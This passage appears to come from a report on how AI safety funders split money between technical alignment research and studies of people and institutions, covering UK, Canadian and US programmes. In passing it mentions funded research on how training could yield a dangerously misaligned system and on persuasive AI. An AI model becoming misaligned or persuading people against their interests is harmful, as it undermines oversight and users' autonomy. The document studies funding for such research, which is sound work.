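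AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5 per cent. The systemic programme's success rate was at most 6.7 per cent. Its budget was far smaller, but fewer people applied, so their odds were only slightly worse. The previous section suggested that social scientists may do badly because they apply to small programmes with low success rates. These two programmes do not support that explanation, though success rates could have differed between disciplines within each programme.

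The UK AI Security Institute says the 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and it describes three of them. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bergemann and Morris's team is doing the economic theory mentioned above. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

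*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes two more funded projects. One is a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. The other, *(Mis)aligned Preferences*, will study what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

None of these five descriptions mentions recruiting participants, although several refer to people. LawZero wants to make its system's reasoning easier for people to inspect. A human study could test whether people do inspect it more successfully, but the summary does not mention one. The preferences project might collect answers from people or prove theorems about which answers would be useful.

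Five projects are too few to characterise all 60, and AISI chose three of them to illustrate the programme's range. Even if the five were a random sample and included no human studies, such studies could still make up over 40 per cent of the 60. The call invited experiments on how well people supervise AI, and AISI counts cognitive science among the funded fields, so the other 55 probably include some human studies, but the British record doesn't show how many, which is its largest gap.

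Neither of AISI's two main programmes has produced a second set of awards, which might have shown whether the mix was changing. In February 2026, AISI said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. By August, it thought it "unlikely" that it would run a similar programme in 2026, although it still expected to offer other academic grants.

Another British funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), planned to spend £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. The plan set aside £3.4 million of this, just under 6 per cent, for what ARIA called sociotechnical integration. Theoretical work on how groups make decisions could take up much of that money.

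### Canada's social science projects

Canada provides the clearest example of a safety programme paying for research on people. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes eight projects, all chosen through the call for social scientists and humanities scholars and funded by the Canadian government's safety institute. The summaries are long enough to classify the projects with some confidence.

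| Project | Main method | New data from people? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting misinformation in English and French | Experiments with Canadian participants | Yes |
| Repeated chatbot conversations and political attitudes | Survey experiment in several waves | Yes |
| Artificial empathy and misplaced trust in medicine | Large experiments | Yes |
| Safeguards against persuasive AI in public consultations | Survey experiments and citizens' deliberations | Yes |
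| Indigenous governance of AI | Trial of a jointly designed governance model in a community | Probably |
| Democratic alignment of language models | Economic theory and voting methods | No sign |
| Certifying AI for professional roles | Economic theory and models of interaction | No sign |
| Social context in language models | New model architectures and causal reasoning | No sign |

All eight projects in the programme have sociotechnical subjects, but not all of them collect data from people. At least four do, and five do if the Indigenous governance project counts as fieldwork. Researchers on the other three will mainly build theories or models.

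Some of the experiments also fill gaps in the research. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto will compare voters who talk to a chatbot once with voters who return to the same chatbot repeatedly. They want to know whether people become easier to persuade because the chatbot is familiar or because it tailors its arguments to earlier conversations.

The awards are small, averaging around $125,000 each if the total was slightly more than $1 million (presumably in Canadian dollars). The nationally representative sample in the voting study will use up much of its award, especially as the researchers have to bring people back for several waves.

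Canada was also funding alignment research at the time. CIFAR announced a $1 million commitment to a global AI safety initiative in February 2026. On the same day Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, announced CIFAR funding for two of its projects under the Alignment Project. If both announcements refer to the same money, CIFAR committed roughly equal sums to alignment and to the social sciences within six weeks. That split is far more even than in any of the British programmes, though it covers only one funder over a short period.

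An organisation's label can also be an unreliable guide to the research its staff do. One member of the misinformation project works at FAR.AI, a safety organisation that received $460,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Someone sorting grants by recipient would probably have classified FAR.AI only as technical research.

### Economists, foundations and companies

Outside the safety programmes, Schmidt Sciences made 19 AI at Work grants totalling just over $3 million, an average of about $160,000 each. Nearly all of them fund human studies. They greatly increase the number of funded experiments on people and AI, but research on jobs and wages counts as safety research only under the broad definition.

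Ten philanthropies, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. In September 2026 its *Open Call for Proposals* offered the first $10 million open to applicants across the United States, in grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. Communities must lead the work, which must be in education, labour or the arts. Possible projects include an assembly of teachers to write rules for AI in schools, a workers' campaign against surveillance, and AI evaluations designed around people whom other tests overlook.

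Some of this work would produce valuable evidence about harm, but Humanity AI excludes "research-only" projects, which it defines as those that do not advance community leadership and action. A psychologist could not use the call to fund a standalone laboratory experiment on emotional dependence. Adding the $500 million to a total for sociotechnical safety research would therefore be a mistake, and none of the $10 million had been awarded when the call opened.

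AI companies also pay for outside research on people, usually in smaller amounts. In late 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, a subject that suits psychologists and clinicians. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, converted at $1.30 to the pound, was more than three times as large. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program, which began in 2025, offers small grants for research on how AI affects work and the economy. Either company can end its programme without explaining why.

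### American public money

The US National Science Foundation was funding both kinds of research before any of these programmes began. In 2023 it announced $20 million over two years, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy, for research on safe learning systems, including robustness, detecting unusual inputs and interpreting what models have learned. That year, the foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology also awarded $20 million over five years to TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society. The University of Maryland leads TRAILS, which studies trust in AI, governance, and the participation of affected communities in design.

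The technical programme and TRAILS had the same headline total, but the technical programme's funding came to $10 million a year and TRAILS's to $4 million. TRAILS still received more each year than AI at Work awarded altogether. At least in the United States, sociotechnical research on AI already had some funding before safety funders became interested in it.

Federal support then became much less secure. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants it considered out of line with its priorities, and it named misinformation among the affected subjects. The White House asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget for the year ending September 2026 by more than half. In January 2026 Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion, roughly 3 per cent less than the year before. That total does not show how much went to social scientists, or whether researchers who had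 lost grants got them back.

A small percentage cut in public funding can outweigh all the new programmes. Before the cuts, the foundation's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences spent roughly $300 million a year, most of it on subjects unrelated to AI. A 10% cut would remove $30 million, while Britain's systemic grants, Canada's eight projects and AI at Work total about $9 million. A psychologist at an American university could therefore see several promising new calls for research on AI and still have a worse chance of funding her research staff than in 2024.

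### Larger totals and larger shares

The next table compares the main programmes. The amounts are at different stages and cover different periods, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Year | Mainly technical research | Research or projects on people and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, $10 million offered; National Science Foundation, $20 million over two years | TRAILS, $20 million over five years |
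| 2024 | Open Philanthropy, $12 million or $28 million awarded, depending on the count | AISI systemic grants, £4 million announced |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy, about $40 million expected; Alignment Project, over £15 million announced | AISI systemic grants, up to £4 million awarded to 20 projects |
| 2026 | Alignment Project, over £27 million awarded | CIFAR, over $1 million for eight projects; AI at Work, over $3 million for 19; Humanity AI, $10 million offered |

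The right-hand column has more entries in 2026 than in 2023, which fits the reviewer's impression of movement. Safety institutes in two countries now have programmes that fund research on people, and social scientists have won some of the money. But the left-hand column has grown as well, and no funder has published a yearly breakdown of its grants by method. The closest thing to a repeated measurement is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track, which gave similar amounts to one sociotechnical laboratory in 2024 and another in 2025, but one laboratory a year is too few to show a trend.

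Spending on human studies can rise while their share of funding falls. If every systemic grant were worth the full £200,000, the three to 12 possible human studies among them would have cost between £600,000 and £2.4 million, or 15 to 60 per cent of the programme. If six of the Alignment Project's 60 grants pay for human studies and are of average size, they would add £2.7 million, more than the highest estimate for human studies in the systemic programme. Human studies would then account for only about 11 to 16 per cent of the two programmes' combined £31 million.

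In that example, funding for human studies rose while technical research's lead grew, so an applicant who pointed to the first and a critic who pointed to the second would both be right. The reviewer's remark is compatible with both descriptions. Finding out which one fits AISI would require coding the methods and amounts of all 60 alignment grants, which would take a few days with the full proposals.

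### Which human research gains

Most of the new money for human research goes to experiments. All four of the studies in Canada that clearly involve human research include experiments, and AI at Work favours randomised trials. The Alignment Project also called for experiments on how people judge and supervise AI. This is roughly what we would expect from the interviews by Bo and colleagues.

Economists are doing particularly well, but this doesn't show which methods funders are supporting. Some economists in these programmes will run trials in workplaces. Others, including Bergemann and Morris and the leaders of two Canadian projects, are applying economic theory to AI systems. A funder that reported "more social science" could mean either kind of work, and might not have funded any interviews.

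Qualitative and participatory research has made smaller gains. In Canada, the Indigenous governance project and the citizens' deliberations both give participants a say in the outcome as well as collecting data from them. In Britain, the project on AI risk training for union members may involve similar work. TRAILS built participation into its programme from the start. Humanity AI gives affected communities the most control, but partly by refusing to fund projects that consist only of research.

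An ethnographer who wanted to spend a year watching how nurses use chatbots would struggle to get funding from any of these programmes. AI at Work prefers trials, the Alignment Project is about misaligned systems, and AISI has not announced another round of systemic grants. CIFAR's call might suit her if it reopened and she held a post at a Canadian university. Humanity AI would require a nurses' union or a similar organisation to lead the project, and a plan for what the nurses would do with her findings.
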